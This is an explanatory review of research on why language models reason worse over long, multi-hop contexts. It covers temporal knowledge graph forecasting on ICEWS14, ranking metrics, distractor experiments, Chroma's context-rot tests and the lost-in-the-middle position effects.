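# Why language models reason worse over long, multi-step histories, and whether working through the evidence in steps helps

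## Contexts, hops and event histories: the terms and an example

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question and some material, it produces an answer one small piece at a time. People now give such models very long records, such as legal files, codebases or years of news. Adding relevant material improves the answers up to a point, but past some length it can make them worse. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Chain-of-History Reasoning for Temporal Knowledge Graph Forecasting*, reported a steep decline of this kind in a task where models predict political events. Researchers have since proposed several explanations, and several ways of dividing the work so that a model handles less at a time.

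### Tokens, context and attention

Models process text in tokens, which can be single characters, parts of words or whole words. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of about four characters per token, or about 75 words per 100 tokens. The context is all the text that a model receives with a request, and its length is the number of tokens in it.

The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model accepts at once. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of its Claude documentation, lists a window of one million tokens for the company's current models. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* estimates that 200,000 tokens hold about 500 pages, so a million hold roughly 2,500. The window must also hold the model's answer and any reasoning it writes before answering. The window size determines only how much text fits,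 and Anthropic's documentation warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows.

What connects an answer to a sentence hundreds of pages earlier is a mechanism called attention. At each position in the text, the model builds a list of numbers that represents the token there, and it does so by taking a weighted sum over that token and the ones before it. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the unfinished sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". When the model processes "it", the words "chicken" and "road" both get large weights, since "it" could turn out to mean either. The weights add up to one, so each is a share of a fixed total. The worry that relevant tokens lose their share as other tokens multiply goes by the name attention dilution. The amount of comparing grows quickly as well: Anthropic's *Effective context engineering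 for AI agents* puts it at n² pairs for n tokens. (In a model that only looks backward it is about half that, but doubling the text still roughly quadruples the number of pairs.)

### Finding a fact and using it

To answer from a long context, a model has to find the passages that matter and draw the right conclusion from them. The passages that the answer depends on are the evidence. Everything else is a distractor, a term used especially for text that resembles the evidence. In-context retrieval means finding and reproducing the right passage from text already in the context, and is separate from the retrieval that search engines do.

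A model can find the evidence it needs and still fail to reason from it. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. The problem sets x1 to 100, x2 to x1, and x3 to x2 plus 46, and asks for x3. In the short version, the model answered 146. Du and colleagues then put 25,000 spaces between the problem and the question. The model copied out all the conditions correctly and wrote that x2 equals 100. Three steps later, it wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and concluded that x3 could not be determined. A single transcript can't show how often this happens, but the model clearly didn't fail here because it couldn't find the evidence.

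Many questions need more than one inference. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking for the birth date of the lead actor in the film directed by the person who wrote *Dune*. Answering it means finding the writer, then the film, then the actor, then the date. Each inference from one fact to the next is a hop. The result of one hop determines what to look for in the next, so finding the evidence for a multi-hop question already depends on reasoning. Until the earlier hops identify the actor, nothing in the question distinguishes a passage about that actor from passages about other actors.

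### Events as a graph

One form of this problem is event forecasting over a temporal knowledge graph, which is a collection of dated facts. Each fact is written as (s, r, o, t), for subject, relation, object and time. Xia and colleagues use (Germany, Sign agreement, Denmark, 2023-06-02) as one example. A forecasting query, (s, r, ?, t), leaves out the object, and the model has to name it using only facts from before time t.

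Much of the research uses ICEWS14, a dataset of political events in 2014 from a crisis early-warning project. It has 6,869 entities (countries, officials, armed groups, the "citizens" of a particular place), 230 relations and about 90,000 events, each dated to the day. Every entity is a candidate answer to every query. Xia and colleagues give each event to a language model as a rough sentence, such as "Germany Sign agreement with Denmark on the 153rd day". They number the days so that the model can't recall what happened on a known date.

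For a query about Germany, the first-order history is the past events with Germany as subject. The second-order history is the past events of the entities Germany dealt with in those events. A history chain joins the two through a shared entity: Germany did something to X, and X did something to Y.

Xia and colleagues ask whom Germany will support. The correct answer is Ukraine, which does not appear in Germany's own past events, its first-order history. Those events point instead to Denmark, with which Germany signed an agreement, and to Russia, which it condemned. Ukraine appears one step further out, in the fact that Russia is at war with Ukraine, so only the chain from Germany to Russia to Ukraine contains the answer.

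The facts in the chain do not entail that Germany will support Ukraine, so the model also has to supply some political common sense, that a state which condemns one side in a war will tend to support the other. In *RECIPE-TKG*, Akgül, Zhu and colleagues (2025) build a training method for such models around the same idea, which they state as the proverb "The enemy of my enemy is my friend". The chain also runs backward in time from the query. In the Germany example the war comes before the condemnation, and in all the chains that Xia and colleagues print, the second event is the older one.

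A query from the real data is messier: to whom will the government of Nigeria make an appeal on day 340? The government's recent events include a threat against "Education (Nigeria)", criticism of Boko Haram, a statement to Barack Obama and an optimistic comment on Nigerian citizens. The correct answer is a member of the judiciary. One way to reach it is through the optimistic comment, although nothing about that comment suggests that it is the event to follow. Five days before the comment, Nigerian citizens had themselves appealed to a member of the judiciary.

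### How chains multiply

Suppose every entity has b past events, each with a different partner. Then there are b one-step chains from the subject of the query, b × b two-step chains, and in general b to the power k chains of k steps. With 30 events per entity, there are 900 two-step chains and 27,000 three-step chains. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) gives a matching result for knowledge graphs in general, showing that if links fall at random and each entity has b of them on average, the ratio of n-hop facts to one-hop facts is at most b to the power n − 1.

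Thirty is a realistic number. In *Chain of History*, a separate work despite the similar title, Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024) found that each test query in ICEWS14 shares both its subject and its relation with 30.05 past events on average. A first-order history includes every relation, so it will usually be longer for the entities people ask about.

The sentence about Germany and Denmark has 52 characters, or about 13 tokens by OpenAI's rule. Written out in full, 900 two-step chains take about 23,000 tokens, which any current model accepts easily. The 27,000 three-step chains take about 1.05 million, more than the largest window in Anthropic's list. These totals are somewhat too high because many chains begin with the same event. Writing each event only once would reduce the three-step total to about 360,000 tokens. Real entities also deal with the same few partners repeatedly, and the number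 of distinct facts can never exceed the size of the graph. Still, each extra step multiplies the material by a large factor but adds only one fact to the evidence. In the Germany example, the answer depends on two events, while a model given the full two-step history under these assumptions receives 930.

Leaving out the distant events is a poor solution. Akgül and colleagues found that more than 25% of correct answers in their analysis required multi-hop reasoning, and another 4% could not be reached through any chain. A model given only first-order events lacks the evidence for those answers, however well it reasons.

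### Scoring a ranked list

Forecasting models return a ranked list of candidates, and two scores are standard. The mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, takes 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer for each query and averages the results. In the description that *TeRoR* (2026) gives, a correct answer in first place counts 1 and one in third place counts 1/3. Hits@k is the share of queries for which the correct answer is among the top k. For three queries with the correct answer in first, third and twentieth place, the scores work out like this:

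| Query | Rank of correct answer | 1 / rank | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.000 | yes | yes | yes |
| B | 3 | 0.333 | no | yes | yes |
| C | 20 | 0.050 | no | no | no |
| **Score** | | **MRR 0.461** | **Hits@1 0.333** | **Hits@3 0.667** | **Hits@10 0.667** |

MRR depends mostly on the top of the list. Moving query B from third place to first would add 0.222 to the score, while moving query C from twentieth to eleventh would add 0.014. Many researchers multiply these scores by 100, so an MRR of 46.1 equals 0.461.

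Comparing numbers across papers is risky because papers differ in two scoring conventions. The first concerns queries with several true answers; Germany, for example, may support more than one country on the same day. Under "raw" scoring, other true answers can push the target down the ranking, while under "filtered" scoring, the evaluators remove them first. Xia and colleagues report raw scores. The second concerns entities that a model doesn't list. Language models tend to list only a handful of names, whereas older graph-based methods score every entity. Xia and colleagues give each unlisted entity a score of zero so that they can still compute MRR, while Luo and colleagues report only Hits@k.

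A good average score can also hide poor reasoning over chains. Huang, Zhang and Wei (2026) point out in *Strikingness-Aware Evaluation for Temporal Knowledge Graph Reasoning* that over 80% of events in the ICEWS data had occurred earlier in the record. A method that names the most frequent past partner will therefore score respectably without following any chain. Akgül and colleagues separated the queries by whether the correct answer appeared in the events that the model received. Hits@10 was 80 to 83% when it did and below 5% when it did not. Part of that gap is unsurprising, because a model that isn't given the name has to guess among thousands of entities. But the overall score still mostly measures performance on the easy repeats.

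### Steps in one context and steps across calls

The simplest way to have a model work through a problem with many steps is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks it to write out its intermediate reasoning before the answer. Once the model has written "x2 equals 100", that line is part of the context, and the model can use it directly when generating later tokens. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning without being asked. OpenAI charges for the "reasoning tokens" its models produce, even though they don't appear in the answer text.

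This is still single-pass work, meaning one model call that contains the whole context. The model divides its reasoning into steps, but the record is just as long, and the written steps make the context slightly longer. The transcript in which the model lost track of x2 was a step-by-step answer.

Multi-call work also divides the material. A program or another model sends separate requests, each with a limited context, and passes only the results from one to the next. In the Germany example, a first call could receive Germany's 30 events and pick out the condemnation of Russia, and a second could receive that event with Russia's 30. Together, the two calls handle about 60 events, compared with 930 in a single pass. If the first call keeps five events instead of one, the total is 180. Decomposition means dividing a task so that each step handles less evidence or fewer hops.

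Shortening the context this way helps only if the first call keeps the right events, and it must select them before Ukraine has been mentioned. If it keeps the agreement with Denmark and drops the condemnation of Russia, the second call receives a short context that does not contain the answer. A single pass over all 930 events at least includes the right chain.

Whether that trade is worth making depends on why long histories reduce accuracy, which is hard to determine from a forecasting record. Going one hop further adds hundreds of events, and the extra tokens, distractors or inference could each cause a drop in accuracy. What causes the decline, and does decomposition remove it or mostly move the errors into the step of selecting what to keep?

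## What happens to forecasts as more event history is supplied

Xia and colleagues' evidence for the steep decline is a single chart. They tested Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral-8x7B on queries from ICEWS14, giving the models longer and longer lists of past events, with first- and second-order events in the same prompt. Both models' MRR fell once the lists passed a certain length.

The chart's length axis is marked from 50 to 150, apparently counted in events, and the MRR axis is labelled at 33 and 37. If those labels mark the ends of the scale, MRR falls by at most about four points, or a tenth of the score. That is still a large drop for this task, since about four points separate the weakest and strongest of the three graph-based forecasters that Xia and colleagues ran on the same dataset (38.75 and 42.93). But the paper gives no table of the plotted values and no margin of error.

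The longest history, 150 events, is also shorter than both models' context limits. At 13 to 30 tokens per event sentence, it comes to roughly 2,000 to 4,500 tokens, or five to eleven pages. The decline therefore probably has little to do with filling up the context window.

Xia and colleagues suggest that "over-complicated historical information may confuse LLMs", but they did not test this. Their remedy has the model select events before reasoning from them. To support the claim, they cite *Language Models Can Improve Event Prediction by Few-Shot Abductive Reasoning* (Shi, Xue and colleagues, 2023), but the language model in that system never reads a long history. A conventional event model first proposes several possible future events. GPT-3.5 then generates possible causes for each one, a search finds the real past events most similar to those causes, and a separate trained network scores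 how well the events found support the proposal.

Shi and colleagues varied how many past events the scoring network received. On GDELT, a large database of political events taken from news, the rankings improved when the number of events rose from 5 to 10 and got worse beyond that. They attribute the decline to a lower signal-to-noise ratio, since most of the extra events might not be helpful. Weakly related events can apparently hurt a forecaster, even one trained to weigh them. This is weak evidence that language models struggle with complicated histories, because the scoring network isn't a large language model and its rankings got worse after only ten events.

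The original finding therefore comes from two related models, both released in 2023, on one dataset. It is harder to generalise because most other researchers who lengthened the list did not find the same curve.

### Tests in which more history helped

Lee, Ahrabian and colleagues (2023) had already found the opposite in *Temporal Knowledge Graph Forecasting Without Knowledge Using In-Context Learning*. They gave open models, the largest being the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, a plain list of past events without training them for the task. Hits@1 rose consistently as the list got longer on ICEWS14, on the similar dataset ICEWS18, and on two collections of general facts. Their main experiments used histories of 100 events, which is within the range that Xia and colleagues plotted.

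One difference is that these lists held only first-order events, but the scoring also favours long lists. Lee and colleagues number each object in the list and rank the answers by the probability the model gives to each number, so an entity that isn't in the list can't be an answer. With a short list, many queries are impossible to answer correctly, and each added event may make some of them possible. Part of the rise would appear even if the model used long lists no better than short ones.

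A comparison in the same paper partly separates these effects. One version of the list contained only events with the same subject and relation as the query, and another contained any event with the same subject. On ICEWS18, the wider list raised GPT-NeoX's Hits@10 from 0.402 to 0.414 but lowered its Hits@1 from 0.196 to 0.192. The correct answer was in the top ten more often but ranked first less often. On ICEWS14, the wider list raised both scores, Hits@1 from 0.297 to 0.324 and Hits@10 from 0.482 to 0.565. Widening the list further, to include events in which the subject was on the receiving end, lowered Hits@1 for GPT-J, a smaller model, from 0.293 to 0.274 on ICEWS14 and from 0.160 to 0.142 on ICEWS18.

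Luo and colleagues fine-tuned models, training them further on the forecasting task, and tested them with histories of 10, 20, 30 or 50 events. On three of their four datasets, Hits@1 rose with the number of events and then levelled off. The gains were small. Going from 10 events to 20 raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 0.383 to 0.390 on ICEWS05-15, which covers eleven years of political events, and from 0.526 to 0.527 on a dataset of general facts.

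ICEWS14 was the exception, which Luo and colleagues attribute to how they filled the list. They first add events that match both the subject and the relation of the query, starting with the newest. If there are too few, they add events that share only the subject, then events that share only the relation. ICEWS14 queries average about 30 full matches, compared with 56.95 in ICEWS05-15, so a list of 50 events for an ICEWS14 query must include, on average, at least 20 that match only the subject or only the relation.

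This is a reasonable guess, but another experiment in the same paper complicates it. Luo and colleagues removed all the padding in both training and testing, with the list limited to 10 events. Hits@1 on ICEWS14 dropped from 0.339 to 0.325, the largest drop on any of the four datasets, so the padding helped most on the dataset where they suspect it does harm.

One of their examples suggests how both could be true. The query asks whom an entity named "Economist (United Kingdom)" will criticise, and the record contains only one full match, an old criticism of Silvio Berlusconi. The model answered Afghanistan without padding, but correctly answered the United Kingdom when the padding added several statements the same entity had made to that country. Loosely related events may help when there is little other evidence and reduce accuracy when there are already 30 closely related events. Luo and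 colleagues could have checked this by splitting the queries by their number of full matches, but they report only averages. The differences are also close to the limit of what can be detected with this dataset. The ICEWS14 test set gives 14,742 queries if each event is asked about in both directions, so a Hits@1 of 0.34 has a standard error of about 0.004. Going from 10 events to 20 raised the score by about one standard error, from 0.339 to 0.343.

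In *Evolving Beyond Snapshots*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network that isn't a large language model directly on event data and varied how much of the subject's history it received. On ICEWS14, its scores rose steadily, then levelled off at around 32 events and showed no sign of collapsing. If older first-order events were misleading in themselves, we would expect them to hurt this network's forecasts too. The comparison with large language models is imperfect because the network learns during training which events to discount. It also keeps a running record of each entity's state, which may already hold much of what the older events could add.

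### News articles and longer time windows

Human forecasters mostly read news, and a few news articles can take up as much space as a hundred event records. Chang, Ye and colleagues (2024) tested both in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Temporal Event Forecasting*. They used GPT-4 to extract about 12,500 events from 3,692 articles on the Middle East, grouped into 120 stories that each ran for 40 to 60 days. GPT-3.5 then received extracted events, article summaries, or both, and chose the missing object of a later event from six options.

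Chang and colleagues let the system search the past 3, 7, 15, 30 or 90 days. With events alone, or with events and summaries together, accuracy rose and then fell as the window grew. With summaries alone, accuracy did not follow this pattern. Chang and colleagues attribute the fall to the noise added by a longer history.

This looks like the curve Xia and colleagues drew, but Chang and colleagues never supplied more than 20 events and five texts. An average story has about 105 events over some 50 days, or two a day, so a 15-day window already contains more events than the prompt allowed, and a 90-day window covers the whole story. Over the later part of the curve, the prompt probably grew very little, while the pool of material it drew on became larger and older. The number of possible answers stayed at six, so accuracy seems to have fallen without a much longer prompt or more candidates.

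The extra history may have lowered accuracy at the selection step, before forecasting began. In that step, GPT-3.5 picked the relevant entities from a list of those active in the window, and the program then looked up events involving them. A longer window lengthens the list, so the model may have chosen worse from it. It is also unclear how much of the curve is due to chance. With 1,766 events in the test set, an accuracy of about 0.35 has a standard error of about one percentage point.

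The source of the material had a clearer effect. GPT-3.5 scored 0.275 with no history and 0.323 with article summaries from the same story. With summaries found by searching across all the stories, it scored 0.243, which was worse than with no history. Both kinds of summaries were limited to five texts, so the relevance of the articles must account for most of the difference. The source made less difference for extracted events, with the model scoring 0.353 on events from the same story and 0.340 on events from any story.

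Chang and colleagues also added article summaries to a list of events chosen by fixed rules, which makes the prompt longer and richer at the same time. They did this with three models, two of which they also fine-tuned:

| Model | Events only | Events and summaries | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.3290 | 0.3154 | −0.0136 |
| Llama-2-7b | 0.2225 | 0.2157 | −0.0068 |
| Vicuna-7b | 0.2027 | 0.2524 | +0.0497 |
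| Llama-2-7b, fine-tuned | 0.5057 | 0.4977 | −0.0080 |
| Vicuna-7b, fine-tuned | 0.5271 | 0.5798 | +0.0527 |

The losses are small enough to be chance, but the two gains are probably real. Both belong to Vicuna-7b, which also wrote the summaries. It may find its own summaries easier to use, or it may make better use of text in general. The same additional material raised one model's score by five points and didn't help the others, so we can't predict from the amount of news alone whether forecasts will improve.

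### What else changes with the length

A longer event history differs from a shorter one in at least five ways. It has more tokens. Its average event is less relevant, because any sensible procedure puts the best matches in first. If the list runs backward in time, the added events are older. Once the first-order events run out, the rest have to be second-order, and using them takes another hop. Each new event may also bring in a new name, which gives the model one more candidate answer. The tests with language models changed different combinations of these:

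| Test | Material added | Prompt length | Second-order events | Candidate answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | Events, about 50 to 150 | Grew | Yes | Grew | Fell past a threshold |
| Lee and colleagues | Events about the subject | Grew | No | Grew | Rose |
| Luo and colleagues | 10 to 50 events, padded if necessary | Grew | No | Grew | Rose, then level, except on ICEWS14 |
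| Chang and colleagues | Events and articles from 3 to 90 days | At most 20 events and five texts | Possible | Six throughout | Rose, then fell, except with summaries alone |

The effects of token count and relevance are the hardest to separate because both explanations predict the same curve. For example, 30 full matches for an ICEWS14 query make up 60% of a list of 50 events and 20% of a list of 150. If accuracy is lower with the longer list, the cause could be that the model has three times as much text to process, or that four out of five events are now irrelevant.

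The number of candidates can produce a decline without any change in how well the model reads. Suppose that the correct answer appears somewhere in the list with probability c, along with m wrong names. Suppose also that the model, comparing the right name with each wrong one, makes a mistake with probability e, independently each time. If the model never guesses a name outside the list, then

Hits@1 = c × (1 − e)^m

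If e is 1%, a short list with 20 wrong names that contains the answer 60% of the time gives an accuracy of 0.60 × 0.99^20, or 0.49. A longer list with 60 wrong names that contains the answer 75% of the time gives 0.75 × 0.99^60, or 0.41. Accuracy drops by eight points even though the model is just as good at each comparison and the list contains the answer more often. If the longer list had only 40 wrong names and contained the answer 80% of the time, accuracy would rise to 0.54. These numbers are invented, and real mistakes are not independent, but the example shows that one curve can rise and another fall simply because the added events bring in correct answers at different rates.

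Extending a history further back in time will usually bring in both outdated facts and real causes. Wang (2026), in *Temporal Evidence-Parameter Co-Alignment for LLM Reasoning over Temporal Knowledge Graphs*, argues that a search can return facts that are each relevant to a question but out of date for the day the question is about, or inconsistent with one another. This suggests that adding older events is risky. Yet Shi and colleagues got much worse results when they supplied the ten most recent events than when they looked for likely causes, and the causes they found were often not recent. In *LANTERN in the Event Stream*, Jin, Chang and colleagues work within a tight limit on prompt size by scoring past events for both stable patterns over a long period and sudden changes over a short one.

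Second-order events may well be part of the reason the two results differ, since accuracy rose when Lee and colleagues added only first-order events to the list and fell when Xia and colleagues included both kinds. But the two groups also used different models, wrote the events differently and scored the answers differently. Xia and colleagues give only the total number of events at each length, so we can't tell how the mix of first- and second-order events changed with length. They also found that their own method forecast better with selected second-order events than with first-order events alone, so such events are unlikely to be harmful in general.

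An experimenter can separate these causes only by varying them one at a time. Blank padding adds tokens without adding candidates or hops. Replacing some events with less relevant ones of the same length, about the same entities, changes the relevance but not the prompt's length. Keeping the text but asking a question that needs one more inference changes only the number of hops. Event records are poorly suited to these experiments because nobody knows which past events an outcome depended on. The cleaner experiments use questions and arithmetic problems, where the experimenter writes the evidence and knows which sentences the answer requires.

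## Distracting material and the position of the evidence

A single irrelevant sentence can lower a model's accuracy. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one to each of 100 easy grade-school arithmetic problems, such as the shoe size of somebody's neighbour. OpenAI's Codex, prompted to reason step by step, solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. Its accuracy was lower when the added sentence was on topic (63.1%) than when it was off topic (80.7%), and lower when the sentence named, say, the father of someone in the problem (68.3%) than when it named a stranger (76.6%). One sentence hardly changes a problem's length, so the harm must have come from its content.

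### More distractors, more steps

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built problems in which they could set the number of distractors and the number of reasoning steps separately. Each problem starts as a graph whose nodes are quantities and whose links show which quantities are needed to compute others. A program picks one path as the solution and adds quantities off that path as distractors. It then turns every quantity into a sentence and shuffles the sentences.

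In one example, the Arts Campus has three T&T supermarkets, and the Science Park has one more Zion market than the Arts Campus has T&T supermarkets. The Arts Campus also has four times as many meat markets as the Science Park has Zion markets. The question asks for the number of meat markets. Another sentence defines the number of seafood supermarkets as the sum of the other three quantities. A model can calculate that sum correctly, but it doesn't help answer the question.

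Yang and colleagues tested six models on problems with 1 to 15 distractors and 2 to 5 steps, using 100 problems for each combination. They counted a solution as correct only if every intermediate equation was right. On five-step problems, increasing the distractors from 1 to 15 lowered Grok-3-Beta's score from 43% to 19% and GPT-4.1's from 26% to 2%. The extra sentences add only a few hundred words, which is far below the models' context limits.

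They also fitted a formula to the error rate E, with m for the number of distractors and rs for the number of reasoning steps:

E(m; rs) ∝ m^δ(rs)

The exponent δ measures how quickly errors grow as distractors are added. For Grok-3-Beta, Yang and colleagues give about 0.11 for two-step problems and about 0.49 for five-step problems. Going from 1 distractor to 15 would then multiply the error rate by 1.35 at two steps and by 3.8 at five. The factor of 3.8 can't be right for the scores above, because it would raise Grok-3-Beta's five-step error rate from 57% to more than 100%. The rate actually rose to 81%, a factor of 1.4, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.13. Their charts may still support the claim that distractors do more harm in longer chains, but the exponents shouldn't be used for prediction.

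A training experiment in the same paper is more convincing. Yang and colleagues trained a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on 30,000 problems of up to 15 steps. After training on problems without distractors, it solved 82.0% of new problems without distractors and 35.9% of new problems with them. After training on heavily distracting problems, it solved 82.3% and 78.0%. Its score on problems without distractors barely changed, but most of the loss from distractors disappeared. Distraction therefore seems to be a separate weakness from poor arithmetic or reasoning, and one that training can reduce. The improvement did not carry over well to problems of more than 15 steps, where every version of the model scored below 25%.

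Text that doesn't contain the answer can sometimes help. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) prompts Llama-3.1-8B to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of". The model's top continuations were "love" and "football", but they shifted to "Spanish" when the prompt also stated that the primary language in Russia is Russian. The added sentence gave no evidence about Argentina but made clear that the answer should be a language. The loosely related events in the "Economist (United Kingdom)" query may have helped in a similar way.

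### Chroma's tests with growing filler

Distractors also matter in much longer texts. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) covers 18 models, including versions of GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. Chroma sells retrieval software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models do better with less text. But it released its code, and the basic design is simple enough for others to repeat.

Chroma placed one sentence containing the answer, called the needle, in a long stretch of filler text, either essays by the investor Paul Graham or research papers. One question was about the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate, and the answer in the needle was to write every week. Chroma kept the question and the needle fixed while varying the amount of filler, and tested eight lengths and eleven needle positions. Accuracy fell as the filler grew. Chroma reports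 accuracy almost entirely in charts, so the direction of its results is clearer than their size.

The wording of the needle affected how fast accuracy fell. Chroma wrote eight needles for each topic and scored how similar each was in meaning to the question, with a maximum score of 1. Scores for the essay needles ranged from 0.445 to 0.775. The better models found even the least similar needles in short texts, but their accuracy on these dropped faster as the text grew.

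Chroma then added one or four distractors written to resemble the needle. One gave the best advice from a college professor, and another gave advice from the classmate that the narrator no longer believed. A single distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, and these drops grew as the text got longer. Some distractors lowered accuracy much more than others. When they failed, Claude models often replied that they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a wrong answer with confidence.

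All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the filler than when the filler was a coherent essay. Chroma had expected the opposite, because the needle interrupts a coherent essay and should be easier to spot there. Both versions contain the same sentences and have the same length, so neither length nor the content of individual sentences can account for the difference. The order of the surrounding text must matter, but Chroma doesn't explain how.

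Chroma's conclusion that input length is the primary cause of the decline in its basic test goes too far, because more filler adds competing sentences as well as tokens, and Chroma deliberately wrote the needles to blend in with the filler's topic. In the Graham essays, models found needles about research papers more easily than needles about writing, but in the collection of research papers the choice of needle made little difference. Separating length from content requires filler with nothing in it to compete with the evidence, such as blank space.

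In one of Chroma's tests, models had to copy out a list of 25 to 10,000 repetitions of a word, with one different word somewhere in it. They did worse as the list grew, even though it contained nothing misleading. But the answer grew with the input, so the errors may have come from writing a long answer rather than reading a long list.

### Evidence in the middle

The position of the evidence in a text can matter as much as the material around it. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia, only one of which contained the answer to a question. The others were the closest matches a search system found that did not contain the answer. With 20 passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8% of questions correctly when the right passage came first, 53.8% when it was tenth and 63.2% when it was last. With no passages, it answered 56.1%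 correctly, which is more than when the right passage was tenth.

Position also changed how much harm the extra passages did. These are the results for the version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with the longer context window:

| Position of the right passage | 10 passages | 30 passages |
|---|---|---|
| First | 76.9% | 73.4% |
| Near the middle (5th of 10, 10th of 30) | 61.0% | 50.5% |
| Last | 62.5% | 63.7% |

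Adding twenty distractors lowered scores by about ten points when the right passage was near the middle and by 3.5 points when it came first, but did not lower them when it came last. Thirty passages came to about 4,400 tokens, close to the upper estimate for the longest event lists that Xia and colleagues used, so the position of the evidence may also have affected their forecasting results.

The similarity of the distractors explains only part of the loss in accuracy. When Liu and colleagues used random Wikipedia passages instead of close matches, every model did better, but accuracy still dipped when the answer was in the middle. They also tried placing the question both before and after the material. This solved the simpler task of finding a matching code in a long list, but made little difference to how well the models answered questions about passages.

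One proposed explanation for this shape is the way the models are built. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives mathematically that the start and end of the text have a stronger influence even before training begins. The dip in the middle, measured in a small Qwen model, deepened during the first 100 training steps. If the dip is there from the start, training has to overcome it, and models seem to differ in how far it does. Liu and colleagues found that the smallest Llama-2 model favoured only the end of the text, while the larger ones favoured both ends. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) summarises other research in which the preferred position changed with the model, the length of the text and the task.

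More recent models have improved, though not in every setting. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a school arithmetic question at the end or in the middle of other material. The material was either solved arithmetic problems, unanswered ones, or ordinary prose. With 64,000 tokens of solved problems, the older MiMo-v2-Flash fell from 96% at the end to 8% in the middle. Four newer models gave these results:

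| Model | Solved problems, 64,000 tokens: end | Middle | Unanswered problems, 8,000 tokens: end | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 96% | 100% | 68% |
| GLM-5.1 | 96% | 98% | 100% | 64% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94% | 96% | 98% | 78% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | 68% | 100% | 44% |

Each figure rests on only 50 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. The larger drops are clearly real, but they may not show that the models overlook facts in the middle. In this experiment the question itself moves, and when other unanswered questions surround it, a model may answer one of those instead. When the question was in the middle, 76% of the five older models' wrong answers matched the answer to a surrounding problem, compared with 22% when it was at the end. Repeating the question at the end of the 8,000-token texts brought all nine models back to within four points of their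 normal accuracy.

Results on other tasks are mixed. In *MGAL* (2026), a test of long documents in several languages, accuracy was still lowest in the middle for tasks about words and paragraphs, but most models did best in the middle when restoring a missing sentence. Chroma found no notable effect of position in its needle tests. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) found only a marginal effect with passages from real search systems, which put at least one highly distracting passage among the top ten for over 60% of queries. A position that reduces the influence of the right passage also reduces that of a misleading one, so the two effects partly cancel out. Arranging the passages to suit the positions a model uses best worked no better than shuffling them.

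### When two facts lie apart

A multi-hop question requires evidence from more than one place, and a model can overlook any of the passages it needs. Baker, Raut and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between*, gave models 20 documents, of which two to four were needed to answer the question. On the two-hop questions of MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that link facts from several Wikipedia passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 56.2% when the two needed documents were first and second, 41.2% when they were tenth and eleventh, and 38.2% when they were tenth and fifteenth.

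Baker and colleagues conclude that distance between the documents lowers accuracy in addition to their position. Moving one document changes both, but their full results allow a rough correction. For documents in places 5 and 10, for example, the fair comparison is the average of two cases in which the documents were adjacent, at 5 and 6 and at 10 and 11. The table makes this comparison for HotpotQA, another set of two-hop questions:

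| Places of the two documents | GPT-3.5-Turbo: adjacent pairs, average | GPT-3.5-Turbo: apart | MPT-7B: adjacent pairs, average | MPT-7B: apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | 73.9% | 73.8% | 48.5% | 41.6% |
| 5 and 10 | 71.3% | 70.0% | 45.8% | 38.5% |
| 10 and 15 | 72.1% | 70.2% | 48.0% | 41.5% |
| 15 and 20 | 73.4% | 71.1% | 51.4% | 47.2% |

Separating the documents lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy by at most about two points, but lowered the much smaller MPT-7B's by four to seven. Distance therefore seems to matter, at least for some models. Baker and colleagues also tried replacing the documents with short summaries. This made position matter less, but GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 70–77% to 56–61%, probably because the summaries left out necessary facts.

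Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, dispute the role of the distance between relevant documents. They divided 18 documents into a beginning, a middle and a final third, and placed the two documents needed to answer a question in the same third or in different ones. They tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 1,246 questions from MuSiQue and 402 from NeoQA, a dataset of invented news events. On MuSiQue, moving the two documents further apart within the same third changed accuracy by about two points on average, while moving both to another third changed it by about eight. They conclude that accuracy depends on the document in the worse position, and call this the "weakest link effect".

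Their scores support a milder version of that claim. Ministral-8B scored 29.7% with both documents in the first third, 18.7% with both in the middle, and 21.5% with one in each. Qwen2.5-14B scored 35.7%, 28.2% and 30.1% in the same three cases. For both models, the mixed score is about halfway between the weaker of the other two scores and their average (24.2% for Ministral-8B and 31.9% for Qwen2.5-14B).

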